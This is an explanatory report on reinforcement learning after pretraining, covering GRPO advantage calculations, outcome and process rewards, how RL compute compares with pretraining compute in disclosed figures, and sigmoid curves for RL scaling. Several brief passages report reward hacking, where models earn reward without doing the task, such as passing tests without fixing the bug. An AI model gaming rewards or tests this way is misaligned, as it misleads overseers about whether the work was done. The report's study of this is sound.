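# How compute for reinforcement learning after pretraining scales, and whether outcome rewards extend task horizons

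## What is reinforcement learning after pretraining?

A large language model first learns to predict text, in a stage called pretraining. In reinforcement learning (RL) after pretraining, the model attempts tasks, a program or a second model scores the attempts, and training makes the high-scoring attempts more likely. Developers first used RL on language models mainly to make chatbots helpful and inoffensive. Since late 2024 they have relied on it to improve models at mathematics, programming and long tasks that involve software tools.

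### From predicting text to attempting tasks

In pretraining, a model learns to predict each token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large body of text from the tokens before it. Each prediction produces a small correction to the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output. Developers track progress with the pretraining loss, the model's average error in predicting text held out of training, where lower is better. The model that pretraining produces is called the base model.

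Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) describes a base model pretrained on 30 trillion tokens of web pages, code, books, academic papers and news, then on another 3.55 trillion in a middle phase weighted toward science, mathematics and coding. According to Microsoft AI, these stages give a model "broad predictive competence and knowledge" but do not determine how it should behave, how it should solve long tasks or how much computation it should use for an answer. Given a bug report, a base model will produce a plausible continuation, which might be a fix, another bug report or a forum argument about the bug.

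Post-training is everything developers do to turn a base model into a useful one. *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training* (Lambert, 2026) divides it into supervised fine-tuning, where the model imitates example answers, training on human preferences, and reinforcement learning (RL) with verifiable rewards. In the last of these, a program such as a unit test or an exact-match check scores the model's answers.

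### One update on one coding task

Suppose the task is to repair a faulty function, and the developer has tests that the repaired program must pass. The model makes eight separate attempts from the same starting point. Each complete attempt, including the reasoning, tool calls and final answer, is called a rollout. The rollouts differ because the model randomly samples each token according to the probabilities it assigns to the possible next tokens.

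The training software runs the tests on each result and records a reward of 1 if they all pass and 0 if they don't. If two of the eight rollouts pass, the pass rate, which is also the group's average reward, is 0.25. The software subtracts this average from each reward to get the rollout's advantage, a measure of how much better or worse it did than the model's usual attempt at this task. The two successes each get 1 − 0.25 = +0.75 and the six failures each get 0 − 0.25 = −0.25, so the eight advantages add up to zero.

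The software then changes the parameters. The rule has a simple core, which Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, writes in roughly this form:

$$\Delta\theta \;\propto\; A_i \,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$$

θ stands for the model's parameters, π is the probability the model gives to token *a* after the text *s*, and *A* is the advantage of rollout *i*. The gradient term is the direction in which to move the parameters to make that token more likely. The parameters move in that direction if the advantage is positive and in the opposite direction if it is negative. The software adds up these contributions over every token of all eight rollouts. Since each rollout has only one advantage, every token in a successful rollout gets the same +0.75, whether it is in the line that fixed the bug or in an idle remark in the reasoning.

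This method is group-relative because it scores each rollout against others on the same task. The best-known group-relative method is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. The usual method before it, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), trains a second model, typically about as large as the first, to predict the expected reward at each token. GRPO uses the group's average reward instead, which saves a good deal of memory and computation.

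GRPO in its original form has one more step, dividing each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

With two successes in eight attempts, the standard deviation is about 0.43, so dividing by it turns +0.75 into +1.73 and −0.25 into −0.58. Other results work out as follows.

| Successes in eight | Success, before division | Failure, before division | Success, after division | Failure, after division |
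|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 0 | none | 0 |
| 1 | +0.875 | −0.125 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +0.75 | −0.25 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +0.50 | −0.50 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.125 | −0.875 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | none | 0 | none |

Dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards for each task enlarges the signal most on tasks that the model nearly always solves or nearly always fails. Some researchers regard this as a bias and leave the division out. Lambert notes that a lone success on a hard task then counts for less, though it may be just the rollout worth learning from. The choice may matter little in practice. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems with this division, with division by the standard deviation of the whole batch, and with no division, and got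 similar results.

The top and bottom rows of the table matter more, because when all eight rollouts fail or all eight succeed, every advantage is zero and the group contributes nothing to the update, even though generating it used compute. A model with a 1 percent pass rate on a task will fail all eight times in about 92 percent of groups. Groups in which every rollout succeeds become more common as training continues, because the model learns to solve more of its tasks reliably. The training system in *DAPO* (2025) therefore discards both kinds of group and keeps sampling until it has filled the batch with groups that contain both successes and failures.

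A real run repeats the update thousands of times, each time on many tasks. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes one in unusual detail. To train its experimental model R1-Zero, DeepSeek generated 16 rollouts for each of 32 questions per step and ran 10,400 steps, for a total of about 5.3 million rollouts. DeepSeek kept the updates small with a clipping rule and a penalty. The clipping rule removed the incentive to move a rollout's probability far from its value when the model generated it. The penalty discouraged drift from a reference copy of the model, which DeepSeek refreshed every 400 steps. Over the run, accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American high-school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent.

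### Rewards for results and rewards for steps

The 0 or 1 in the coding example is an outcome reward, a single score given at the end of the rollout for the final result. A process reward scores intermediate steps. *DeepSeekMath* describes GRPO with both kinds. In the process version, a separate model scores each reasoning step, the software normalizes the scores across the group, and a token's advantage is the sum of the scores for its own step and all later ones. In a rollout of three steps with normalized scores of +1, +0.5 and −1, tokens in the first step get an advantage of +0.5, those in the second −0.5 and those in the third −1. The second step's own score is positive, but its tokens get a negative advantage because the sum includes the third step's −1.

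An outcome reward provides no such breakdown. In one of the six failed repairs, the model may have found the bug at once and then misspelled a variable name, and the update makes the correct diagnosis less likely along with the misspelling. In one of the two successes, it may have spent half the rollout on a wrong approach, and the update reinforces those steps too. Working out which steps of a rollout caused its success or failure is the problem of credit assignment. *VeriGate* (2026) points out that GRPO with an outcome reward doesn't solve this problem, since every step in a rollout gets the same advantage.

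The method works anyway because the errors tend to cancel. Correct diagnoses appear more often in rollouts that pass than in rollouts that fail, so over many groups, training makes them more likely while having little net effect on irrelevant remarks. The number of groups needed depends on how much else happens in each rollout. In *From Reasoning to Agentic*, a survey of credit assignment for language models, Zhang (2026) calls equal credit a crude approximation that still works on shorter rollouts. It is less informative on long ones because a wrong tool call at the third turn brings the same penalty to dozens of sound actions after it.

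Developers favor outcome rewards largely because they are easy to apply at scale. Once a test suite exists, a computer can run it on millions of rollouts, and nobody has to judge the individual reasoning steps. Reliability is another reason. DeepSeek chose not to use learned reward models on reasoning tasks, for outcomes or for steps, because in its experience large-scale RL leads to reward hacking against them, where the model earns the reward without doing the intended task. Retraining the reward models would also have taken more compute and complicated the process.

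DeepSeek also wanted the model to develop its own way of reasoning. It suspected that human patterns of reasoning would limit what the model explored, so it started R1-Zero from the base model with no worked examples and put no constraint on the content of the reasoning. A second reward, with the same weight as the one for correctness, covered only format, such as placing the reasoning between the right markers. The model's responses grew longer during training, and it checked and revised earlier steps more often, though DeepSeek had not directly rewarded either habit.

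All this depends on having a result that a program can check, and no program can test for helpfulness in general. When DeepSeek trained the final R1 model, it therefore used learned reward models for general requests. It limited the preference-based rewards to the last 400 of 1,700 steps in the final RL stage because it had found that using them for longer could lead to reward hacking. Tests can be exploited too, since a program that passes them without fixing the bug still earns a reward of 1.

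### From games to reasoning models

RL is much older than language models. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026) describes its classic problems as games like backgammon and Atari titles, where a program takes thousands of small steps in a simulator that can be reset freely. PPO comes from that tradition, and OpenAI used it to master the video game Dota 2. In 2022 OpenAI used PPO to train a language model, InstructGPT, with a reward model trained on human comparisons of answers.

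The turn to checkable problems became public in September 2024 with OpenAI's o1. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reported that o1's accuracy on the AIME rose steadily with more RL and with more time spent reasoning before each answer. OpenAI disclosed little about the method, but DeepSeek published its recipe for DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025, and other laboratories built on it. RL, once a modest finishing stage, has since become a major use of compute at the leading developers. The tasks have also changed, from single answers to work in which the model acts, sees what happens and acts again. According to Zhang, these rollouts typically run for 10 to 100 turns or more and often total 100,000 to 500,000 tokens.

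### Two meanings of "horizon"

People describe both these rollouts and the tasks behind them as "long-horizon", and the word covers two different quantities.

One is step count, the number of actions or dependent subproblems in a rollout. It matters for credit assignment because it determines how many decisions share one reward.

Time horizon is a measure that the evaluation organization METR introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). METR times skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks, runs a model on the same tasks, and fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the human working time. The model's time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50 percent. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the figure measures the difficulty of a task rather than how long the model runs, and that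 models are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, largely because they take fewer actions. METR would count a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, not as a thousand-hour task.

A task that takes a person a long time may take a model few turns, and the reverse. A hard proof might take a mathematician a day and a model one response, while a web form might take a person ten minutes and a model sixty clicks. The time a rollout takes on the developer's machines is a third measure. It is not a time horizon, which is based on how long tasks take people. Lambert reproduces Microsoft AI's figures for a million rollouts from one day of a production run. Competitive programming problems had a median duration of 34 minutes and took one turn, tool-use tasks 12 minutes and 13 turns, and software engineering tasks 93 minutes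 and 249 turns.

### Compute and task length

How performance grows as developers put more compute into RL is a separate question from how the learning signal from a single final reward changes as tasks get longer. A rising curve of performance against compute therefore doesn't by itself show that models will be able to complete longer tasks.

Measuring how performance improves with RL compute doesn't show whether RL can teach a model to complete longer tasks. Khatri and colleagues used more than 400,000 GPU-hours to measure how pass rates respond to RL compute, but they tested problems that a model answers in one response, mostly with a limit of 16,384 tokens for prompt, reasoning and solution together. Extra compute meant more passes over the same set of problems, so the resulting curves describe the returns on tasks of roughly fixed length, not on a task with 250 turns. Conversely, an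 experiment might show that an agent can learn from one reward after 250 turns without showing whether ten times the compute would make that agent much better or hardly better at all. A rollout ten times as long also takes at least about ten times as much compute to generate, so the same compute budget yields about a tenth as many pass-or-fail rewards.

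## How much compute goes to reinforcement learning compared with pretraining?

When DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, RL took about 4 percent as many chip-hours as pretraining the base model. About a year later, the coding company Cursor reported that post-training one of its models had used more compute than pretraining the base model. But developers count compute in different units and include different things in the total, so comparing their figures requires first checking what each one covers.

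### Counting the operations

Researchers usually measure training compute in FLOPs, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation such as an addition or a multiplication. Reading or generating a token takes about 2 FLOPs per parameter, one multiplication and one addition. Training on a token takes about 6, because working backward through the model to calculate how each parameter should change takes about 4 more. Many large models use only some of their parameters for each token, so the count includes only these active parameters.

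Pretraining uses text that already exists, so it costs 6 FLOPs per active parameter per token. In RL the model first has to generate the text, which adds 2 and brings the total to about 8. With *N* active parameters and *D* tokens,

$$C_{\text{pre}} \approx 6\,N\,D_{\text{pre}} \qquad C_{\text{RL}} \approx 8\,N\,D_{\text{RL}}$$

A hypothetical model with 30 billion active parameters, pretrained on 15 trillion tokens of text, would take 6 × 30 billion × 15 trillion, or 2.7 × 10²⁴, FLOPs to pretrain. If the developer then ran 10,000 RL updates, each on 1,024 rollouts of 30,000 tokens, the RL stage would involve about 10 million rollouts and 307 billion tokens. It would take about 7.4 × 10²² FLOPs, or 3 percent of the pretraining compute. If the rollouts were 300,000 tokens long and nothing else changed, the RL stage would use 27 percent as much compute as pretraining. Coding agents do produce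 rollouts of that length, so a developer that moves from mathematics problems to long coding tasks can increase its RL compute tenfold without running more updates.

The number of parameters drops out when one formula is divided by the other:

$$\frac{C_{\text{RL}}}{C_{\text{pre}}} \approx \frac{4}{3}\cdot\frac{D_{\text{RL}}}{D_{\text{pre}}}$$

RL therefore uses as many FLOPs as pretraining when it processes three quarters as many tokens, regardless of model size. For the hypothetical model, that means 11.25 trillion tokens, which is 375 million rollouts of 30,000 tokens or 37.5 million rollouts of 300,000.

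The figure of 8 is a rule of thumb that leaves out the extra compute for attention, the part of the model that relates each token to earlier ones. That compute becomes substantial in very long rollouts. The figure also assumes that the developer trains once on everything the model generates. If a run discards half its rollouts because every attempt in a group passed or every attempt failed, it generates two tokens for each one it trains on, which raises the figure to about 10 FLOPs per parameter. Checking each token against a frozen reference copy of the model, as DeepSeek did, adds another 2.

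### FLOPs, GPU-hours and dollars

A developer pays for chips by the hour, whether or not they are busy. RL has low utilization, which is the share of a chip's peak arithmetic speed that a job uses. In pretraining the chip processes many tokens at once, but in generation it produces each rollout one token at a time, so it spends much of its time moving parameters out of memory and little on arithmetic. Chips may also sit idle while the slowest rollouts finish.

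Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, an analysis for the research group Epoch AI, assume a utilization of 0.05 to 0.20 for RL and 0.15 to 0.35 for pretraining. An appendix to their article has a still lower range for RL, 0.01 to 0.10. They convert FLOPs into money as follows:

$$\text{cost} = \frac{\text{FLOPs}}{\text{peak FLOPs per second} \times \text{utilization} \times 3600} \times \text{price per GPU-hour}$$

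A GPU-hour is one chip running for one hour, and Denain and Wu assume it costs $1.50 to $3.00. They use a peak of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOPs per second for Nvidia's H800. On a chip with that peak, pretraining the invented model at a utilization of 0.25 takes about 3 million GPU-hours, or $6 million at $2 an hour. The RL stage with short rollouts, at a utilization of 0.10, takes about 207,000 GPU-hours, or about $410,000. The RL stage is 3 percent of pretraining in FLOPs but 7 percent in GPU-hours. The GPU-hour share depends heavily on which utilization figures one picks from the ranges in Denain and Wu's main text.

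| Utilization in RL | Utilization in pretraining | RL relative to pretraining in GPU-hours, 30,000-token rollouts | The same, 300,000-token rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.15 | 2% | 20% |
| 0.10 | 0.25 | 7% | 68% |
| 0.05 | 0.35 | 19% | 191% |

In the bottom row, the RL stage with long rollouts uses nearly twice as many GPU-hours as pretraining but performs about a quarter as many operations. A developer could truthfully describe that run as mostly RL if counting GPU-hours, or as mostly pretraining if counting operations.

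A training stage's share of cost matches its share of GPU-hours only if every hour has the same price. The two shares can differ if the developer generates rollouts on older, cheaper chips or also has to pay for the ordinary computers that run the test suites. Two runs with the same FLOP count can also differ in cost because chips perform more operations per second on 8-bit numbers than on 16-bit ones.

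### What developers have disclosed

According to DeepSeek's published figures, the RL run for its experimental model R1-Zero took about 100,000 GPU-hours on H800 chips, or 3.75 percent of the roughly 2.66 million used to pretrain the base model, DeepSeek-V3. That percentage excludes the final R1 model, for which DeepSeek then used roughly another 46,000 GPU-hours, including the time to produce example answers for it to imitate.

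The ratio was probably much smaller in FLOPs than the 4 percent measured in GPU time. DeepSeek-V3 has 37 billion active parameters and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so pretraining took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOPs. If R1-Zero's 5.3 million rollouts averaged 8,000 tokens (an assumption, since they grew longer during training), the RL run used about 1.3 × 10²² FLOPs, or 0.4 percent of pretraining. These estimates imply a utilization of around 0.035 for the RL run and 0.35 for pretraining, both relative to the chip's 16-bit peak. The RL utilization is below the range in Denain and Wu's main text but within the one in their appendix.

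OpenAI has been vaguer about its RL compute. When it released o3 in April 2025, it said it had increased RL training compute by another order of magnitude, which is generally taken to mean that o3 used about ten times as much as o1. OpenAI didn't publish a baseline, so o3's RL compute could have been around 10 percent of its pretraining compute if o1's was 1 percent, or about equal to it if o1's was 10 percent.

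xAI reported a jump of the same size in July 2025, from Grok 3 to Grok 4, and it did relate the result to pretraining. It described Grok 4's RL as training at pretraining scale, and at the launch it showed the two stages as about equal. If the two models had similar pretraining, Grok 3's RL stage was about a tenth of its pretraining. The comparison came without a count of FLOPs or GPU-hours for either stage, and the choice of unit matters here. If the stages were equal in GPU-hours, then at utilizations of 0.10 and 0.25 the RL stage performed only 40 percent as many operations.

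DeepSeek's ratio has risen more slowly. In its December 2025 report on V3.2, DeepSeek put the post-training budget at more than 10 percent of the cost of pretraining.

In February 2026, Cursor's *Introducing Composer 1.5* reported that post-training the company's new coding model took more compute than pretraining the base model. Cursor made the model by scaling RL "20x further on the same pretrained model" as its predecessor, Composer 1. If 20x means twenty times the compute and nearly all the post-training was RL, then Composer 1's RL had already used more than 5 percent as much compute as pretraining. But the announcement doesn't specify the unit behind the 20x, and post-training can include supervised fine-tuning. Cursor also didn't name the base model or give its size there.

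Composer 1.5 is the clearest case on record of post-training using more compute than pretraining, but it's a narrow case because Cursor makes coding agents. A company that wants one kind of skill has less reason to spend on broad pretraining than one that sells a general assistant. Such a company may not have to pay for pretraining at all. According to Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5*, the later models Composer 2 and Composer 2.5 start from Kimi K2.5, an open model by the Chinese company Moonshot. When a developer builds on another company's model, we can infer little from the ratio of RL to pretraining compute about how the developer divided its own budget. Cursor is also training a much larger model from scratch with SpaceXAI, using ten times the total compute, but has not said how it will divide that compute between the training stages.

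### Why RL could not keep growing tenfold

Total training compute sometimes fell during this shift. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that GPT-5, released in August 2025, used less training compute than GPT-4.5, although OpenAI's earlier generations of models had each used around 100 times as much as the one before.

According to Epoch AI, until about September 2024 most language models used around 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training. The methods behind reasoning models then made extra post-training unusually productive. Epoch AI roughly estimates that these methods would let a developer cut pretraining compute by a factor of ten and get the same performance. For example, if GPT-4.5 cost $200 million to pretrain and $2 million to post-train, a model trained with the new methods would achieve the same performance with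 $20 million of pretraining and the same $2 million of post-training. Epoch AI warns that the factor of ten rests on limited data and varies by benchmark.

This explains why OpenAI could use less compute but not why it didn't apply the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5. Epoch AI argues that OpenAI had neither the time nor the preparation. Post-training at that scale needs many trial runs, which are slower and more expensive on a large model, and a large supply of good tasks, which take time to design. Meanwhile, Anthropic's models were ahead at coding, and customers had been expecting a GPT-5 since 2023. A smaller model is also cheaper to serve, though Epoch AI is unsure how much that mattered. Epoch AI inferred all of this from outside the company. The claim that GPT-5 used less compute also covers only the final training run, and Epoch AI thinks GPT-5 probably took more compute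 than GPT-4.5 once experiments are included.

Developers could afford to scale RL rapidly as long as it was a small part of total training compute. Suppose a model gets 100 units of pretraining and 1 unit of RL. Multiplying the RL by ten raises the total from 101 to 110, or about 9 percent. The next tenfold increase brings the total to 200, and the one after that to 1,100. Epoch AI cites an estimate that developers could scale RL tenfold every four months, which would take them through all three steps in a year. In September 2025, Epoch AI concluded that such growth could last little more than another year, because by then tripling RL would mean nearly tripling the whole training budget.

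Josh You of Epoch AI, in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, estimates that total compute spending is growing about fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI, far slower than a thousandfold a year. Once RL uses as much compute as pretraining, it can't grow much faster than total spending for long.

For a while, a developer could in principle increase its RL compute faster than its budget by moving money from experiments into one very large RL run. The final training run is a small part of what a developer spends on research. Denain and Wu estimate that final runs made up 9.6 percent of OpenAI's spending on research and development compute in 2024, and 12.3 and 22.6 percent at the Chinese companies Z.ai and MiniMax over roughly the following year. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic data and models that were never released. But if Epoch AI is right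 about GPT-5, OpenAI was short of experiments, among other things, and cutting them would make a large RL run harder to carry out well.

Epoch AI also predicted that GPT-6 would need more training compute than GPT-5 and probably more than GPT-4.5. OpenAI has since released GPT-6 models without publishing their training compute, so nobody outside the company can check the prediction.

### When the stages overlap

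All these ratios are based on the assumption that pretraining and RL are separate stages in training one model. The technical report on DeepSeek V4 (2026) describes an exception. DeepSeek first trained specialist models, each in one area such as mathematics or coding, with supervised fine-tuning followed by RL. It then combined their abilities in a single model by distillation, in which one model learns to imitate another. The final model generates its own rollouts, and training moves its probabilities for each token toward those of the relevant specialist. Researchers call this on-policy distillation because the text comes from the model being trained rather than from its teacher.

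In the final stage, the model learns from its own attempts, as in RL, but the training signal is a specialist model's rating of every token rather than an outcome reward. The specialists got their abilities partly from outcome rewards, so RL contributed to the released model even though much of it was used to train other models.

Suppose the developer of the invented model from before trains ten specialists from its base, each with the RL run of 7.4 × 10²² FLOPs. Together, these runs use 27 percent as much compute as pretraining. The final model then generates another 10 million rollouts of 30,000 tokens. Each token takes 2 FLOPs per parameter to generate, 2 for a specialist of the same size to evaluate, and 6 to train on, which adds up to about 3 percent of pretraining compute. Counting only reward-based training of the released model gives no RL compute. Counting the distillation as RL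 gives 3 percent of pretraining, and also including the specialists gives 31 percent.

Composer 2.5 mixes the two methods within a single run. Cursor trains it with ordinary rewards, but at selected points it also inserts a hint into the text and trains the model to act without the hint as it would have acted with it. Cursor also did further pretraining on the Kimi model, so its own training included both pretraining and RL. Epoch AI raises a similar question about synthetic data, asking whether a small model's training compute should include the compute used to train a larger model that generated some of its training text. There is no agreed answer, and a single ratio of RL to pretraining will become less informative as developers use more of their models to train others.

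### Anthropic's figures from 2026

Two disclosures by Anthropic in the second half of 2026 concern how the company uses its compute, and neither separates RL from pretraining.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, from September, proposes that developers report how they allocate compute, how much of their research AI performs, and how well they oversee their AI agents. The allocation measure separates research compute for safety from compute for other AI research and development, and work led by AI from other work. Safety work accounted for about 6 percent of Anthropic's research compute in one week of July 2026, according to EconoTimes in *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*. An RL run could fall into any of these categories, depending on its purpose and who led it.

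The second disclosure, about total training compute, came on December 4, when Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish said that most of the Claude models released in 2026 had used less than 10²⁶ FLOPs, some of them much less, and that people generally overestimate the figure. The Chinese technology site IT之家 covered the statement in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). McCandlish attributed much of the recent progress to better algorithms rather than to more compute alone. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that he later clarified that the count includes post-training and RL.

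Including RL makes the number more useful because it rules out a small pretraining run followed by a huge, uncounted RL stage. But it is a loose limit on RL. A model with 100 billion active parameters could use exactly 10²⁶ FLOPs, half of them in RL. At 8 FLOPs per parameter per token, that half would cover more than 60 trillion tokens, or around 200 million rollouts of 300,000 tokens each. A model that spent only 2 percent of its training compute on RL could also fall within the limit. The pretraining loss curve that Anthropic released the same day doesn't help divide the total between pretraining and RL, since Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, notes that loss doesn't depend on the RL stage.

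Vladimir Nesov, who estimates the size of models from prices and hardware, also pointed out in a reply to backslashN that the word "most" in the statement doesn't rule out that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, used more than 10²⁶ FLOPs. Nesov had earlier guessed that the Claude Opus 4 models began with about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOPs of pretraining in 8-bit arithmetic, and lowered the guess after the announcement. Anthropic also believes that it trains more efficiently than its competitors. If it does, the upper limit on its training compute is a poor guide to theirs.

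10²⁶ FLOPs would cost little compared with what Anthropic spends. Denain and Wu's formula, with a utilization of 0.25 and a price of $2 per GPU-hour, gives a cost of about $225 million on H800-class chips, or about $390 million if half the operations are RL at a utilization of 0.10. Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure, by You's figure, is nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. That sum also covers serving customers, but it leaves a lot of room for experiments and unreleased models, whose RL compute isn't included in any figure for a released model.

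Outside estimates can fill only some of the gaps. Ritchie (2026), in *AI leaders say they want to be transparent*, says that companies have not directly reported the exact training compute for any of the leading models, that Epoch AI's estimates can be off by a factor of 30, and that almost none of the past year's leading models have an estimate. An error that large in the total would make any RL share calculated by subtraction unreliable. Proposals for fuller reporting don't necessarily address the split between RL and pretraining either. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, wants outside auditors to verify how companies use their compute, but his example categories are AI research, safety research and serving outside customers.

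OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have not published RL FLOPs for any of their current models. They also haven't published the number and average length of their rollouts, which an outsider could use with the active parameter count to calculate the FLOPs.

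## How does performance grow with reinforcement learning compute?

Developers can estimate the result of a large pretraining run from small ones, because pretraining loss follows a power law. Jared Kaplan and colleagues reported in 2020 that the loss falls smoothly as model size, data and compute grow. For compute, the simplest form of the law is

$$L = \frac{k}{C^{\alpha}}$$

where *L* is the loss, *C* is compute, and *k* and α are constants that researchers fit to small runs. Every tenfold increase in compute multiplies the loss by the same factor. If α is 0.05, that factor is 0.89, and a loss of 3.0 falls to 2.67, then 2.38, then 2.12. RL has no law this well established. Researchers mostly measure its progress by pass rate, which can't go above 100 percent, and they have fitted several different curves to it.

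### A curve with a ceiling

Khatri and colleagues use an S-shaped curve, or sigmoid, for the pass rate *R* after *C* GPU-hours of RL:

$$R = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

*R*₀ is the starting pass rate and *A* is the ceiling the curve approaches. *C*mid is the compute at which the model has made half its eventual gain, and *B* sets how steeply the curve rises around that point. Suppose a model starts at a pass rate of 0.2 and has a ceiling of 0.6, with *B* = 1 and *C*mid = 2,000 GPU-hours.

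| GPU-hours | Pass rate | Gain from the last tenfold increase | Distance from the ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.236 | | 0.364 |
| 2,000 | 0.400 | 0.164 | 0.200 |
| 20,000 | 0.564 | 0.164 | 0.036 |
| 200,000 | 0.596 | 0.032 | 0.004 |

Going from 2,000 to 20,000 GPU-hours raises the pass rate from 0.40 to 0.56. The next tenfold increase raises it to 0.60, a fifth of the previous gain for ten times the compute. A developer who stopped at 2,000 GPU-hours and expected every further tenfold increase to add 0.164 would predict the first gain correctly but greatly overestimate the later ones. If *B* were 2, the model would reach 0.596 at 20,000 GPU-hours.

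Well beyond *C*mid, the sigmoid's distance from its ceiling shrinks as a power law, so the sigmoid and a power law with a ceiling look the same there. They differ in how well they fit the earlier part of a run. Khatri and colleagues fitted both to a run that leveled off near 0.65. The power law gave a ceiling of 1.0 when fitted to data from 1,500 to 50,000 GPU-hours, and 0.74 when the data started at 5,000 GPU-hours. The sigmoid gave 0.645 both times. The power law gave the right ceiling only when fitted to late data, such as 30,000 to 60,000 GPU-hours, and by then a developer has already paid for much of the run.

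### What raised the ceiling and what only saved time

For most of their 400,000 GPU-hours, Khatri and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model on about 53,000 mathematics problems. They held back 1,000 of these and had the model attempt each one 16 times after every 100 updates. Their fits exclude roughly the first pass through the training problems, when the pass rate rises quickly and almost linearly.

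*The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* combined the best settings it found into a recipe called ScaleRL and ran it on an 8-billion-parameter model for 100,000 GPU-hours. A curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours closely predicted the rest. This is a good test of whether the run would level off but a weak test of how fast it would rise, because by the fitted constants (*B* = 1.70, *C*mid = 10,909) the model had made 93 percent of its eventual gain by 50,000 GPU-hours and 98 percent by the end. A larger model, Llama 4 Scout, also followed its predicted curve from 16,000 to 45,000 GPU-hours. Its ceiling was 0.71, and it overtook the 8-billion-parameter model with a sixth of the RL compute.

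Two technical choices raised the ceiling substantially in early tests. One was the loss, the formula that turns advantages into parameter changes. The DAPO loss has a clipping rule, like DeepSeek's, that drops some tokens from the update. A newer loss, CISPO, keeps those tokens but caps their weight, and it reached a clearly higher ceiling. The other was numerical precision. The software that generates rollouts and the software that trains on them compute slightly different probabilities for the same token. Computing the model's last layer with 32-bit numbers reduced this mismatch and raised the fitted ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61.

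Longer rollouts and larger batches also raised the ceiling, but they slowed early progress. When Khatri and colleagues raised the limit on generated tokens from about 14,000 to 32,000, the ceiling rose from 0.610 to 0.645 and *C*mid rose from 2,542 to 11,272 GPU-hours. Increasing the batch from 768 rollouts to 2,048 had almost the same effect. A developer who compared these settings after a few thousand GPU-hours would have picked the shorter rollouts and smaller batches, despite their lower ceilings.

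Other choices mainly changed how quickly performance approached its ceiling, including how to average the loss over rollouts, how to normalize advantages, and whether to generate rollouts while training continues. The two groups overlap, though. Khatri and colleagues list the choice and order of training problems as affecting speed, but in their test the fitted ceiling rose when they stopped training on problems the model already solved 90 percent of the time.

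Each choice's effect on the ceiling also depended on the other choices. A second round of tests, each lasting 16,000 GPU-hours, started from the full recipe and undid one choice at a time. The resulting ceilings were all within 0.02 of one another, which is about the variation between three identical runs. Even going back to DAPO's loss or to lower precision made little difference to the 8-billion-parameter model's ceiling, although DAPO's loss slowed learning. The most likely explanation is that several of the changes protect against the same instability, so any one of them can be removed if the others remain. The original setup became unstable after about 3,500 GPU-hours, so a low ceiling in the first round may partly reflect training that was starting to fail.

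### Where the curve applies

The held-out problems came from the same collection as the training problems, so the curve predicts performance on more problems of the same kind. In runs with small batches, however, Khatri and colleagues saw the pass rate on held-out problems keep rising after scores on outside benchmarks had stopped improving. The runs also made about ten passes over the training problems in 16,000 GPU-hours. Each rollout was a single response, and the researchers leave training over many turns to future work.

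Each curve also describes only one base model. A developer who changes the model has to do enough RL on the new one to fit *A*, *B* and *C*mid again. In *How to scale RL* (2025), an essay in his newsletter Interconnects, Lambert argues that the curves therefore have a narrower use than pretraining laws. Developers can use a pretraining law to choose the model size and amount of data before the big run starts, whereas an RL curve helps them choose which algorithm to run for longer on a model they already have. Lambert also points out that Khatri and colleagues didn't study how the choice of training data changes the results.

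The recipe may not carry over to weak models and hard problems either. In *CoScale-RL*, Chen, Gao and Wu (2026) used it as a baseline when training a 0.5-billion-parameter model on combinatorics and probability problems. It did better than plain GRPO on two of four mathematics tests and worse on the other two, all by small margins. They were promoting their own method and had less reason to tune this one, but the result still shows that the recipe doesn't always beat plain GRPO.

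Some runs don't follow a sigmoid. *Rethinking Expert Trajectory Utilization in LLM Post-training for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) fits sigmoids to most of its RL runs, but for unstable ones it uses the best score before the collapse as the ceiling. The sigmoid describes stable training, and a developer can't assume that a large run will be stable.

### Why a pass rate has to flatten

A pass rate cannot exceed 1, so one that keeps rising must eventually rise more slowly, even if the model improves at a steady pace. Suppose a model's odds of solving a certain kind of problem, the ratio of successes to failures, go up tenfold whenever compute does. If it starts at even odds, it solves 50 percent of the problems, then 91, then 99, then 99.9, so the gains shrink from 41 points to 8 to 1. Its pass rate exactly follows Khatri and colleagues' curve with *R*₀ = 0, *A* = 1 and *B* = 1.

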